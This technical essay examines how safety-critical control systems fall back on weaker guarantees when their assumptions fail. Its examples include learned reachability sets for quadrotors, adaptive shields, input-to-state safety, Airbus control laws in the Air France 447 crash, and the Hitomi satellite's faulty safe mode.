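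The vehicle has to retreat in time. If it first detects the draught when V is 0.2, every level set still available to it, from 0 to 0.2, includes states inside the draught, so the theorem no longer helps.

The global test calculates the probability that the bound is correct everywhere on at least one level set between zero and the vehicle's current V. This is much harder than checking one state. If the disturbances at 25 points were independent, 95% confidence intervals at those points would have only a 28% chance of all being correct. Disturbances at nearby points are correlated, which raises that chance but requires calculating a joint probability. Numerical methods could do this efficiently for only about 25 points in total, too few to cover many level sets, so the experiments used the local test.

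### Three flights

Fisac and colleagues flew two types of quadrotor in a room where altitude had to stay between 0 and 2.8 m. A motion-capture system measured the state, and an on-board controller handled sideways movement, so the learning program controlled only vertical motion.

In one flight the program started in mid-air with all its parameters at zero and first let the vehicle fall. The uncertainty set was a fixed ±1.5 m/s². The fallback commanded full thrust at the edge of the certified set and stopped the fall just above the floor. It had to intervene repeatedly while the program failed to climb. The vehicle never crashed during the flight, but the interventions slowed learning because the program learned little from commands it had not issued. The program managed to climb after about 40 seconds, and after about 60 it roughly followed a target that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1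 m.

Another flight tested the learned bound. After ten seconds of flight, the computer fitted a Gaussian process to the data and spent two seconds calculating a new certified set. This set was too large because so little data had produced too narrow a bound. The vehicle soon measured disturbances near the edge of the bound, and the fallback kept it away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the computer produced a third set, between the first two in size, and the low-confidence overrides stopped. The vehicle had left the cautious initial set during the flight but never left the final one, even though the computer had not yet calculated that set for most of the flight.

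In the last experiment, the disturbance bound stayed fixed at ±2 m/s², and the experimenters introduced a disturbance that it did not cover. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upward at the vehicle, so its effect grew as the vehicle descended. Without the online test, the quadrotor hit the ground several times. With the test, the fallback took over near the edge of the airflow and kept the vehicle out of it, and did so again when the target trajectory returned to low altitude.

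The retreat worked even though the fan had partly invalidated the value function it used. It helped that the fan's effect was weaker higher up, so the old bound probably still held on some level sets. A steady downdraught through the whole room would have left no valid level set. It also helped that the effect grew gradually, so the vehicle got a warning before the disturbance became dangerous, which would not have happened with a sharp-edged downdraught. Fisac and colleagues report one flight with the test and one without, which demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it would work.

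The framework also treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state. Switching on a fan breaks that assumption because it changes the disturbance at the same altitude. Fisac and colleagues suggest giving older data less weight when conditions change slowly, but a fan changes them suddenly.

Their analysis also assumes that the disturbance does not depend on the control input, though they say the theory can be adapted. The assumption matters when the fault is in the motors. If the quadrotor in the altitude example loses 20% of its thrust, a measurement at hovering thrust shows a downward disturbance of about 2 m/s², but at full thrust the loss is 2.8 m/s². A computer that treats the measured value as wind would calculate that the vehicle needs 2.2 m to stop from 3 m/s, when it actually needs 3.6 m. This is the Duhem problem again, because the acceleration reading is not enough to determine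 whether to change the wind or the motors in the model.

### Nested uncertainty sets

If the old bound fails everywhere, no level set of the old value function has a proof behind it, and the system needs a certified set for a wider bound. Write S(W) for the largest certified set under the uncertainty set W. Then

> If W₁ ⊆ W₂, then S(W₂) ⊆ S(W₁).

To prove this, let x be any state in S(W₂). Some controller keeps the system safe when it starts at x, under every disturbance with values in W₂. These disturbances include all those with values in W₁, so the same controller works for W₁, and x is in S(W₁).

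The same proof works for the certified set of one fixed controller, such as the recoverable region in Simplex. Fisac and colleagues prove a related result that needs a weaker condition. An invariant set remains invariant under a new uncertainty set if the new uncertainty set lies inside the old one at the invariant set's boundary. These results apply to exact sets, and a program that finds only part of each set can return sets that are not nested.

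Widening the uncertainty set therefore never certifies a new state and usually removes some. The altitude example shows how quickly:

| Largest disturbance d (m/s²) | Height needed to stop from 3 m/s | Fastest safe descent at 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 3.5 m/s |
| 2 | 2.25 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 3 | 4.5 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 3.9 | 45 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 4 or more | no height suffices | none |

Suppose a vehicle is at 2 m and descending at 3 m/s. With the bound d = 1, it needs 1.5 m to stop, so it is certified. Measurements then show that this bound is wrong, and the computer switches to its next bound, d = 3. At the same height and speed, the vehicle now needs 4.5 m to stop, so it is no longer certified.

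The vehicle may still avoid a crash after losing the certificate. From this state, full thrust is enough for any disturbance up to 1.75 m/s², and the true value may be 1.5. But if it is 3, the vehicle hits the ground 0.76 seconds later at 2.2 m/s. No other fallback can prevent this, because the vehicle is already using full thrust.

### Starting inside the smaller set

Outside S(W₂), every controller fails under some disturbance in W₂. A fallback can therefore have a guarantee under W₂ only if the state is inside S(W₂) when the fallback takes over. Nobody knows in advance when measurements will refute W₁, so the designer has to choose W₂, the weaker assumption on which the fallback will rely, before operation begins and keep the state inside S(W₂) from the start.

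The system switches to the fallback for W₂ at the boundary of S(W₂), whether or not W₁ has failed. Safety then no longer depends on detecting that W₁ has failed. The tighter bound, W₁, can still help the primary controller plan efficient manoeuvres inside S(W₂).

A larger bound reduces performance. A vehicle that allows for d = 3 may descend at only 58% of the speed permitted for d = 1 at the same height. If it brakes as late as each bound allows, it takes 1.7 times as long to come to rest from a given height. As d approaches 4 m/s², the permitted speed approaches zero, so a designer cannot choose a very large bound just to be safe.

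Fisac and colleagues discuss an earlier method that follows much the same rule, learning about the dynamics to improve performance but enforcing the constraints with a robust model fixed beforehand. They object that such a model restricts exploration at best and at worst fails to keep the real system safe. Both objections are correct, but the bound their own method learns from data can also be wrong. In an earlier version of the work, *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues mention both the performance lost to excessive caution and the danger of inaccurate learned constraints.

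A designer can also build the allowance into the value function. *ConDR* (2026) trains a neural network to compute a deliberately pessimistic value function with a margin ε, so that it remains valid for model errors up to ε. The exact version of this function overstates the danger by at most ετ, where τ is the planning horizon. In simulated aircraft encounters, the loss of accuracy grew in proportion to ε. If the model error exceeds ε, the proof no longer applies, and the system is in the same situation as the vehicle at 2 m.

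### Shields that start with the wide bound

A system can start with the wide bound and relax it as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without repeating the safety proof. A shield is runtime assurance for a learning program. An expert writes a model with unknown quantities and proves offline that the shield is safe for all admissible bounds on those quantities. In operation, the shield only has to insert the current bounds.

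One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound θ₋ and an upper bound φ₊. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train can always brake at a rate of at least θ₋B − φ₊, so at position x and speed v it is safe as long as

> x + v²/(2(θ₋B − φ₊)) ≤ e

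Better measurements raise θ₋ or lower φ₊, which shortens the braking distance and enlarges the certified set. Feng and colleagues require that, for every shield, tightening a bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total failure probability, and each update uses up part of it. The program that selects measurements has no access to their values, so it cannot keep only the favourable ones. It also cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle. If the environment satisfies the shield's assumptions, the probability of ever violating the safety condition stays below the chosen total.

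Feng and colleagues tested the shields in simulation, and the results show how much keeping the wide bound permanently reduces performance. The returns below measure performance on each task, and higher is better. The crashes are averages per training run.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, wide bound only | Return, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
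| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No shielded program crashed during or after training. With only the wide bound, the robot never learned to cross the river, because the shield could not learn where the bridge was and so had to keep the robot off it. Following the design rule would therefore prevent the robot from completing that task.

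The simulated environments met the shields' assumptions, so the experiments do not show what happens when an assumption is false. Feng and colleagues state that there is no guarantee in that case. The algorithm also replaces a bound only with a tighter one. This is right if θ and φ are constant but dangerous if they change. Suppose a train with B = 1 m/s² starts with the bounds θ₋ = 0.5 and φ₊ = 0.1. The shield allows 500 m for braking from 20 m/s. After measurements tighten the bounds to θ₋ = 0.9 and φ₊ = 0.05, it allows 235 m. If the rails then ice over and the original values become the true ones, the shield still allows 235 m, and the train passes e at about 15 m/s.

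The initial bounds were correct throughout this example, but the train left the set they certified because its controller treated a past measurement as permanently valid. Feng and colleagues' framework can represent a quantity that varies along the track by loosening its bounds as the train moves away from where it was measured, but the designer has to state how fast the quantity can vary. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor retreats when it gets contrary evidence, though with a weaker guarantee. Combining the two approaches would mean using tightened bounds only to improve performance, or letting the tightened bounds expire, while keeping the state inside the set certified for the original bounds.

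### Violations that grow with the disturbance

All these guarantees stop at the outermost bound. A vehicle certified for d = 1.75 has no guarantee at d = 1.76, although it would barely touch the ground. Input-to-state safety replaces this sharp edge with a bound on how far the system can leave the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, define it for controllers based on a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A set is input-to-state safe if the state always satisfies

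> h(x) ≥ −γ(D)

where D is the largest size the disturbance reaches, and γ is a function that is zero at D = 0 and increases with D. With no disturbance the system stays in the original set, and a small disturbance can push it only a little way out.

An ordinary safe controller may not have this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example ẋ = −x + x²u with the limit x ≤ 2. With u = 0, x decays towards zero and stays safe. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input when x = 2, the rate of change becomes −2 + 4 = 2, and x grows without bound.

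They fix this by adding a term to the controller that pushes harder where the input has a stronger effect on h. Let a be the strength of that effect. The disturbance can lower h at a rate of at most aD, while the new term raises it at a rate of a². In the worst case, together they contribute a² − aD = (a − D/2)² − D²/4, which is never less than −D²/4. In the example, the new controller is u = −x², and by the theorem x stays below 2 + D²/4 if it starts at or below 2.

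The bound is conservative. For D = 1 it allows x to reach 2.25, but x actually falls from 2 immediately. For D = 10 it allows 27, but a constant disturbance of that size takes x only to about 3.1. Multiplying the extra term by a constant ε changes D²/4 to D²/(4ε), so a larger ε gives a stronger push and a tighter bound. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) replaces the constant with a function, so the strength of the push can vary.

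This kind of controller does not need to know D, so a wrong estimate of D does not by itself invalidate the theorem. But the theorem covers only disturbances that act through the same channel as the control input, which excludes a side wind on a vehicle that can only push up and down. In many systems it holds only for D below some maximum. Kolathaya and Ames consider the global version, which has no maximum, less interesting because a large disturbance then permits states far inside the unsafe region. The actuator must also be strong enough to deliver the extra push. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) addresses the case of limited inputs.

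The quadrotor at 2 m has no spare thrust for an extra push, and it cannot go even slightly below the ground. Its designer can add a buffer by placing the boundary h = 0 above the ground, but the size of the buffer still depends on an assumed largest disturbance. Alternatively, the designer can bound the harm instead of the position. If the vehicle starts at 2 m, descending at 3 m/s, and applies full thrust, it hits the ground at √(4d − 7) m/s when d is above 1.75. The impact speed is 1 m/s for d = 2, 2.2 m/s for d = 3 and 3 m/s for d = 4. At d = 4, no starting height would prevent contact. If the landing gear withstands 2.5 m/s, the vehicle survives up to d = 3.3, nearly twice the disturbance at which it can no longer avoid touching the ground.

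## Airbus flight control laws and Air France flight 447

When a downdraught is too strong for a quadrotor to stay airborne, its designer may still be able to guarantee a survivable impact. Airbus airliners also fall back on weaker guarantees, in steps their designers fixed in advance, when the assumptions behind the stronger ones fail. These aircraft are fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move the control surfaces. Airbus calls the rules for this calculation control laws. The A330 has three main ones (normal, alternate and direct law) and flies under normal law unless something has failed.

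### What each law guarantees

In normal law, pulling or pushing the sidestick commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which is 1 g in level flight. According to *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the computers also limit the pilot's commands to keep the nose between 15° below and 30° above the horizon and the bank angle below about 67°.

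Stall protection has priority over the other limits. A wing's lift grows with its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, up to a critical value. Beyond that value the wing stalls, meaning the airflow separates from it and lift falls. Normal law caps the angle of attack below the critical value, so the aircraft does not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

| Protection | Main measurements | Alternate law 1 | Alternate law 2 | Direct law |
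|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Angle of attack, airspeed | Weaker nose-down command at low speed, plus a warning | The same, or only the warning | Only the warning |
| Overspeed | Airspeed | Reduced | Reduced or absent | Absent |
| Load factor | Acceleration | Kept | Kept | Absent |
| Bank angle | Attitude from inertial sensors | Kept | Absent | Absent |
| Pitch angle | Attitude from inertial sensors | Absent | Absent | Absent |

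The aircraft switches to alternate law 2 if two of the three air-data units, which calculate airspeed, develop faults, if two inertial units do, or if both engines fail. It switches to direct law if all three inertial units or all three primary flight control computers fail. In direct law, the sidestick directly sets the positions of the control surfaces. If direct law is also lost, a mechanical backup lets the pilots hold the aircraft level while they restart the computers.

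Airbus (2023) states that the normal-law protections survive any single system failure, but SKYbrary lists some single faults that put the A330 into alternate law 1, such as a fault in one elevator.

The scheme roughly follows the rule that a system should drop the guarantees whose assumptions have failed and keep the rest. Without a trustworthy airspeed, the computers cannot enforce a speed limit, but they can still limit the load factor, because accelerometers measure it. Alternate law 2 departs from the rule by also dropping the limits on pitch and bank, even though iced speed probes do not affect the inertial sensors. One likely reason is that the same law has to work after many different faults, including inertial ones. A separate law for every combination of faults would preserve more protections, but pilots would have to learn them all.

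### Detecting a wrong airspeed

A Pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. The aircraft derives its speed from the difference between that pressure and the static pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three independent systems for measuring speed, and the flight control computers normally use the median of the three values. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the others. If the remaining two then differ too much from each other, the computers discard both and switch to alternate law 2.

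This procedure avoids part of the Duhem problem, because the computers stop using both of the last two probes without having to identify which is wrong. But the vote relies on probes rarely failing in the same way at the same time. If two iced probes give 90 and 92 knots and a working one gives 275, the computers discard the correct value. A further test therefore triggers alternate law 2 whenever the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which is faster than any airliner slows in normal flight.

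### Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was flying through storm clouds over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were in charge. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation investigation authority, the BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes. Such a blockage makes the aircraft appear to slow down. In an example from the report, an A330 flying at 272 knots has an indicated speed of 97 knots.

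The three measured speeds began to fall within about four seconds of each other.

| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | The autopilot disconnects and the law changes to alternate 2. The pilot flying pulls the nose up, and two brief stall warnings follow. |
| 2:10:16 | Climbing | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds". The nose rises to 11°. |
| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 ft | The left airspeed display recovers after 29 seconds and shows 223 knots. |
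| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 ft | A continuous stall warning begins. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up again. |
| Shortly after 2:11 | About 38,000 ft | All three displayed speeds agree at 185 knots. The angle of attack reaches 16°. |
| 2:11:42 | About 35,000 ft | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 ft/min with an angle of attack above 40°. The speeds become invalid, and the stall warning stops. |
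| About 2:12:17 | Falling | The pilot flying pushes the nose down. The speeds become valid again, and the stall warning restarts. |
| 2:14:28 | Sea level | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the water. Nobody survives. |

In cruise at Mach 0.8, the stall warning sounds when the angle of attack rises by only about 1.5°, which corresponds to losing about 40 knots. The aircraft had already lost about 50 knots in the climb by the time the left display recovered. As the pilot flying kept pulling back, the computers moved the horizontal stabiliser from 3° to 13° nose-up within about a minute, and it stayed there until impact.

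### What worked and what failed

The computers stopped using the wrong speeds almost at once, and the aircraft remained controllable. BEA simulated the first 54 seconds after 2:10 and found that, without inputs from the pilot flying, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. Alternate law therefore gave the crew some time, provided that somebody corrected the roll gently.

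The stall warning was much less robust. It replaces the stall protection in alternate law but depends on some of the same measurements. The angle of attack that triggers it depends on the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when flying fast. With all three probes iced, the computed Mach number was far too low, and the threshold rose to about 10°. BEA calculated that one of the early warnings should have lasted about two seconds longer and that another should have followed. The blocked probes therefore caused a common-mode failure, removing the automatic protection and weakening the warning that replaced it.

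The stall warning also stops if all three measured speeds fall below 60 knots, because the angle-of-attack sensors are unreliable without enough airflow. This rule prevents false alarms, but it relies on an aircraft in flight never getting that slow. In the deep stall, the air met the aircraft from so far below that the measured speeds dropped under the limit. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. BEA found that a renewed warning coincided with a nose-up input on two later occasions. A separate signal for "angle of attack unavailable" would have distinguished missing data from the end of the stall.

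Another fallback, the A330's abnormal attitudes law, had a similar weakness. This law turns off automatic trimming of the stabiliser. Because the flight control computers had rejected all the air data, only extreme readings from the inertial sensors could activate it. The aircraft's attitude never became extreme enough, as its nose was only about 16° above the horizon while it fell.

Flight 447 had no stall protection even after all the displays were correct again, about a minute after the fault began, because the aircraft stayed in alternate law. Keeping alternate law until the end of the flight is justifiable, since two probes can agree and both be wrong. BEA found two other flights on which an autopilot was operating again on speeds that were consistent but false. By contrast, the flight directors, crossbars that show the pilot how to steer, reappeared automatically whenever two speeds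 agreed. For ten seconds from 2:10:26, their vertical mode was set to a climb of 6,000 feet per minute.

### The pilots as the last fallback

Once the autopilot had disconnected, safety depended on the crew. The A330's designers assumed that pilots would recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable and fly without them. Engineers rely on this kind of assumption about people in many systems, including cars that hand control back to a driver, but it is different from assuming a bound on wind or friction.

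The pilots had a procedure for unreliable airspeed readings. Barthe (2007), in Airbus's safety magazine, describes it: if the aircraft is in danger, the pilots first take a few actions from memory, then level off and look for the faulty source. At cruise altitude, the actions from memory included setting the nose to 5° above the horizon and the thrust to a recommended value. At a given weight and altitude, that combination produces a roughly known speed. The procedure could work even with all the Pitot probes blocked, because the inertial sensors measure pitch and the engines have their own instruments.

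The unreliable-airspeed procedure depended on a surprised crew using it, which was a weak assumption. All three pilots on flight 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season, but neither copilot applied the procedure. BEA studied thirteen other cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and found no sign in the recorded data or the pilots' accounts that any crew had applied it. Four of the crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed.

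All thirteen aircraft nevertheless stayed within their flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which they can fly safely. Their pilots mostly held the cruise attitude or descended. These cases could support the argument that the design needs only a crew that avoids large inputs, though BEA chose them partly because data were available, and the events were fairly short. A fourteenth case, on a TAM A330 in November 2003, came closer to an accident. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the angle of attack reached 10°. They responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

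BEA's list of causes includes the crew's inappropriate control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. The blocked probes had made such errors more likely. Within a few seconds the pilots had lost the autopilot, the automatic thrust control, the flight directors and their speed displays, and no instrument in the cockpit displayed the angle of attack. A designer who counts on the pilot as an independent fallback has to consider what information the pilot will still have after the fault. On flight 447, much of the pilots' remaining information came from the same probes whose data the computers had rejected.

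### Grading a broken promise

In control laws, engineers specify by hand how a guarantee weakens, one protection at a time. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) provides a general mathematical counterpart. Engineers often specify a system by a formula such as □p ⇒ □q, where □ means "at every time step", p is an assumption about the environment and q is what the system guarantees. In ordinary linear temporal logic, this formula is true whenever p fails even once, no matter what the system does. The paper replaces true and false with five grades of truth, so that a small violation of the assumption permits only a small violation of the guarantee.

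The grade of □p depends on how often p holds over an endless sequence of time steps:

| Grade | When p holds |
|---|---|
| 1111 | Always |
| 0111 | Always, except for a finite number of steps |
| 0011 | Infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | At a finite number of steps, at least one |
| 0000 | Never |

Each digit records whether p holds in one of four ways: always, always from some step on, infinitely often, or at least once. The formula □p ⇒ □q gets the top grade if the grade of □q is at least as high as that of □p. Otherwise it gets the grade of □q.

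Let p mean that the probes are free of ice and q that the aircraft is within its flight envelope, and suppose the final state of flight 447 continues forever. The ice lasted about a minute, so □p has grade 0111. The aircraft left its envelope and never returned, so □q has grade 0001. The formula therefore has grade 0001, the second-worst, whereas in ordinary temporal logic it would be true because the probes did ice up. If the crew had recovered from the stall and stayed within the envelope, □q would have had grade 0111 and the formula the top grade.

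*Being correct is not enough* (2021) reports a similar result from a software tool that checks such formulas. A sensor kept missing some pedal presses even after the environment began to behave as assumed. Ordinary logic returned "true", while the robust version returned 0011. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) extends the grades to systems with random behaviour.

"Small" has a narrow meaning here because the grades count failures and ignore their size. A stall of two seconds and one of ten minutes both get 0111 if the aircraft recovers. Input-to-state safety limits how far a system strays, but it needs a dynamics model. The robust logic also grades a list of guarantees by its worst member. Permanently losing bank protection would therefore lower the list's grade as much as permanently losing every protection, so an engineer describing Airbus's control laws has to grade each protection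 separately.

A specification of this kind defines what a controller must still do after an assumption fails, but the controller can meet it only with a working sensor and a control surface that has enough effect. If the aircraft has no second source of airspeed, changing the formula does not provide one. Tabuada and Neider show that a program can construct a suitable controller automatically, if one exists. But the program needs a graph of everything the environment and the system might do, and that graph is itself a model. If it omits iced probes, or a stall that invalidates the stall warning, the resulting controller is not guaranteed to handle them.

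### Backup airspeed and later changes

Airbus had already developed an airspeed source that needs no Pitot pressure before the accident. According to FlightGlobal, a backup display calculates speed from the angle of attack and takes altitude from GPS. This works because lift equals the aircraft's weight in steady flight, and lift depends on the angle of attack and the speed. The calculation assumes that the angle-of-attack sensors work and the wing is not stalled, so it can help the crew only before a stall begins. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a newer system that switches between sources automatically and can also derive the speed from the engines.

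More air-data sources also let the system degrade in smaller steps. On a design with four probes, Airbus lists no loss of function when one or two are affected and alternate law when three are. If all four are affected, the backup speed appears, but the autopilot disconnects and the pilots have to fly in direct law. For another design, Airbus describes an autopilot that stays available after a triple air-data failure, while the automatic thrust control keeps the aircraft near the middle of its flight envelope, so the crew has to take over less often.

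Other changes are meant to help crews recognise the fault. A document from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes a red warning that the airspeeds are uncertain, which directs the crew to the right procedure. Airbus planned to introduce the warning on new A320-family aircraft in 2019.

BEA made 41 safety recommendations to aviation authorities, on subjects including pilot training, flight simulators and certification. ATSB's *Instruction and guidance for unreliable airspeed on take-off* reports that Airbus later extended its training guidance to airspeed faults during take-off. The company recommended this training in March 2021 and added a section on these faults to its training standards the following month. The guidance again depends on the crew noticing the fault early enough to stop on the runway.

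## The Hitomi satellite and its faulty safe mode

On flight 447, the pilots could still have recovered the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. A satellite has no crew and spends much of each orbit out of contact with the ground, so it usually has a safe mode, in which it stops its normal work, turns its solar panels towards the sun and waits for instructions. The Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi entered its safe mode on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch, and broke apart within an hour. The satellite cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA), reconstructs the events from telemetry and simulations.

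### A false rotation

Hitomi's software calculated the satellite's attitude, the direction in which it was pointing, from two instruments. A gyroscope unit measured how fast the satellite was turning, and the software added up these rates over time. But gyroscope readings have a small offset, called the bias, which accumulates as the software adds them up. A bias of 0.01 degrees per second makes the attitude wrong by 0.1 degrees after ten seconds. The star tracker, a camera that recognises stars, did not drift in this way, but it delivered only four readings a second and none while the Earth blocked its view. A Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines predictions and measurements according to how reliable each is, compared the two instruments' readings to estimate the bias, which the software then subtracted from the gyroscope readings.

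At about 3:22 that morning, Japan time, Hitomi finished turning from the Crab Nebula towards a distant galaxy. After each turn, the software reset the filter so that it reacted strongly to new star-tracker readings. This saved observing time, but it briefly made the bias estimate too large, until further readings corrected it. On 26 March the star tracker stopped tracking just after the reset, at about 4:10. JAXA believes it had too few bright stars to track, because engineers had not yet changed one of its thresholds from the default. The bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour, although the gyroscopes' original bias was only 0.3.

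The satellite was at rest, so the gyroscopes read almost zero. Subtracting 21.7 gave an apparent rotation of −21.7 degrees an hour. The controller tried to stop this rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy wheels that turn the satellite one way by speeding up in the opposite direction. Once the gyroscopes read 21.7, the controller calculated that the satellite was at rest, but it was actually turning at 21.7 degrees an hour.

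The star tracker was working again by about 4:14 and measured the true attitude. But the software rejected any star-tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. The error in that estimate was growing by 21.7 degrees an hour, so it had passed 1 degree in less than three minutes. The designers had chosen this rule because the star tracker was sometimes noisy and the gyroscopes were fairly accurate without it. On 26 March the estimate was wrong, so the software rejected the correct readings that could have fixed it.

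### Six hours without an alarm

Hitomi had to keep its solar panels within 30 degrees of the sun, and its sun sensor could measure that angle directly. But the sensor was accurate only over a 20-degree range, and the project team wanted to avoid unnecessary switches to safe mode, which would interrupt observations. The fault check therefore calculated the sun's direction from the controller's attitude estimate. According to that estimate, the satellite had not moved, so the check kept passing while the true angle grew to about 123 degrees.

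The designers had considered two other alarms. One would have triggered when the sun left the sensor's full 41-degree field of view. Counting back from 123 degrees puts this at about 6:15, almost four hours before the satellite entered safe mode. The other would have triggered when the software stopped updating its estimate from the star tracker. The team left this problem to controllers on the ground, but nobody communicated the procedure to them properly.

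Hitomi's telemetry showed the wrong attitude and abnormal temperatures during three passes over ground stations in Spain and Australia, at 5:49, 7:31 and 9:52. But since 17 March the agency had used these stations only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody was monitoring the telemetry.

Meanwhile, the reaction wheels were storing more and more angular momentum. Normally, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field remove the excess, but they also depended on the attitude estimate, which was wrong, so they did not work properly. By the last contact, the stored momentum had reached 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to the limit of 120. JAXA estimates that it passed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10. The software then treated the wheels as faulty and switched to safe hold, a safe mode that used thrusters instead.

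Safe hold did not need the old attitude estimate. It switched to the satellite's backup gyroscopes, sun sensor, processor and thrusters. The thrusters were then supposed to stop any rotation and turn the satellite until the sun sensor found the sun. After that, the satellite would have rotated slowly with its panels facing the sun until controllers sent new commands.

### Thrusters that fired the wrong way

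To turn the satellite, the software specifies a torque, or twisting force, in the positive or negative direction about one of three axes. A table called the drive matrix converts this torque into firing times for four thrusters. The table has six columns, one for each direction about each axis. Every entry should be zero or positive because a thruster cannot fire for a negative time, but in Hitomi's table, the non-zero entries for all three negative directions had minus signs.

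JAXA explains the effect with a simplified matrix of zeros and ones, and a request for 100 units of torque in the negative direction about the Z axis:

| Thruster | Correct entry | Entry used | Calculated firing time | Time after the fuel-saving step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

Firing all four thrusters for the same time produces no net torque, so to save fuel the software subtracts the shortest of the four times from each. Here the shortest time was −100, so subtracting it added 100 to all four. Thrusters 1 and 3 fired instead of 2 and 4, which is the pattern for a positive torque. The same happened on the other two axes.

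With this table, the controller could correct a negative spin but not a positive one. When the spin was positive, the controller commanded a negative torque, but the thrusters produced a positive one. The satellite spun faster, so the controller commanded a larger torque. Before safe hold, the satellite had been turning at 0.006 degrees per second. According to JAXA's structural analysis, the solar arrays would break off at their bases at about 150 degrees per second. The optical bench, an extended structure carrying an X-ray imager, would fail at between 90 and 125 degrees per second. Both arrays and the bench very likely broke off.

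The error originated in the extension of the optical bench in orbit, which changed the satellite's centre of mass and its moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned), so engineers had to update the control parameters. On 25 February, the agency and a support company decided to adjust the thruster parameters as well, although the operating plan did not mention this step. The company used two development tools that had no manual. One produced a matrix with minus signs, which the operator had to remove before typing the numbers into the other. The operator had used the tools before but had never done this task, and did not know that the signs had to be removed.

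A simulation could have revealed the mistake. The operator asked a colleague to run one but did not explain that the new thruster parameters needed checking, and nobody checked them. The agency did not ask for the results before ordering the upload, which took place on 28 February. JAXA's chronology shows that the wrong table had been on board for 27 days when the satellite entered safe mode, although Scientific American's account puts the upload after that point.

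### Two kinds of failure

Hitomi was lost through a common-mode failure followed by a latent fault, which is a fault that has no effect until the faulty part is used. The common-mode failure was in the attitude estimate, which the controller, the fault check and the electromagnets all relied on. The stuck bias made the controller turn the satellite and disabled the check that should have detected the turn.

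The wrong drive matrix and the bad estimate had different causes. With a correct matrix, safe hold would probably have recovered the satellite, since it had already discarded the bad estimate. Hitomi would have continued observing on 26 March if the estimate had been correct, but the next use of thruster safe hold would have had the same result. Switching to redundant thrusters did not help, because the software was using the wrong matrix to choose which thrusters to fire.

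The claim that safe hold would protect Hitomi could have passed the test for a sound fallback claim that was applied to the braking car, because a stuck gyroscope bias is no evidence that the thruster table is wrong. But nobody had evidence that the table was right, either. An engineer therefore needs positive evidence for each premise of a fallback, and checking that the first failure doesn't cast doubt on the premise is not enough. In Simplex, the proof of the baseline controller provides some of this evidence, but a proof about the intended thruster table would not have covered the one that Hitomi's operators uploaded.

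The two faults did have common organisational causes. JAXA found that the project had detailed requirements for observations but few for safety, and that its project managers were also responsible for the scientific results. This helps explain both the fault check that protected observing time and the hurried parameter change.

### Ariane 501 and the identical backup

The first flight of the European Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, ended after its active and backup inertial reference units failed for the same reason. The two units, which measured the rocket's attitude and velocity, were identical and ran the same software. If the active unit failed, the main computer was supposed to switch to the backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the backup stopped first, about 37 seconds after the start of engine ignition, and the active unit stopped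 0.05 seconds later.

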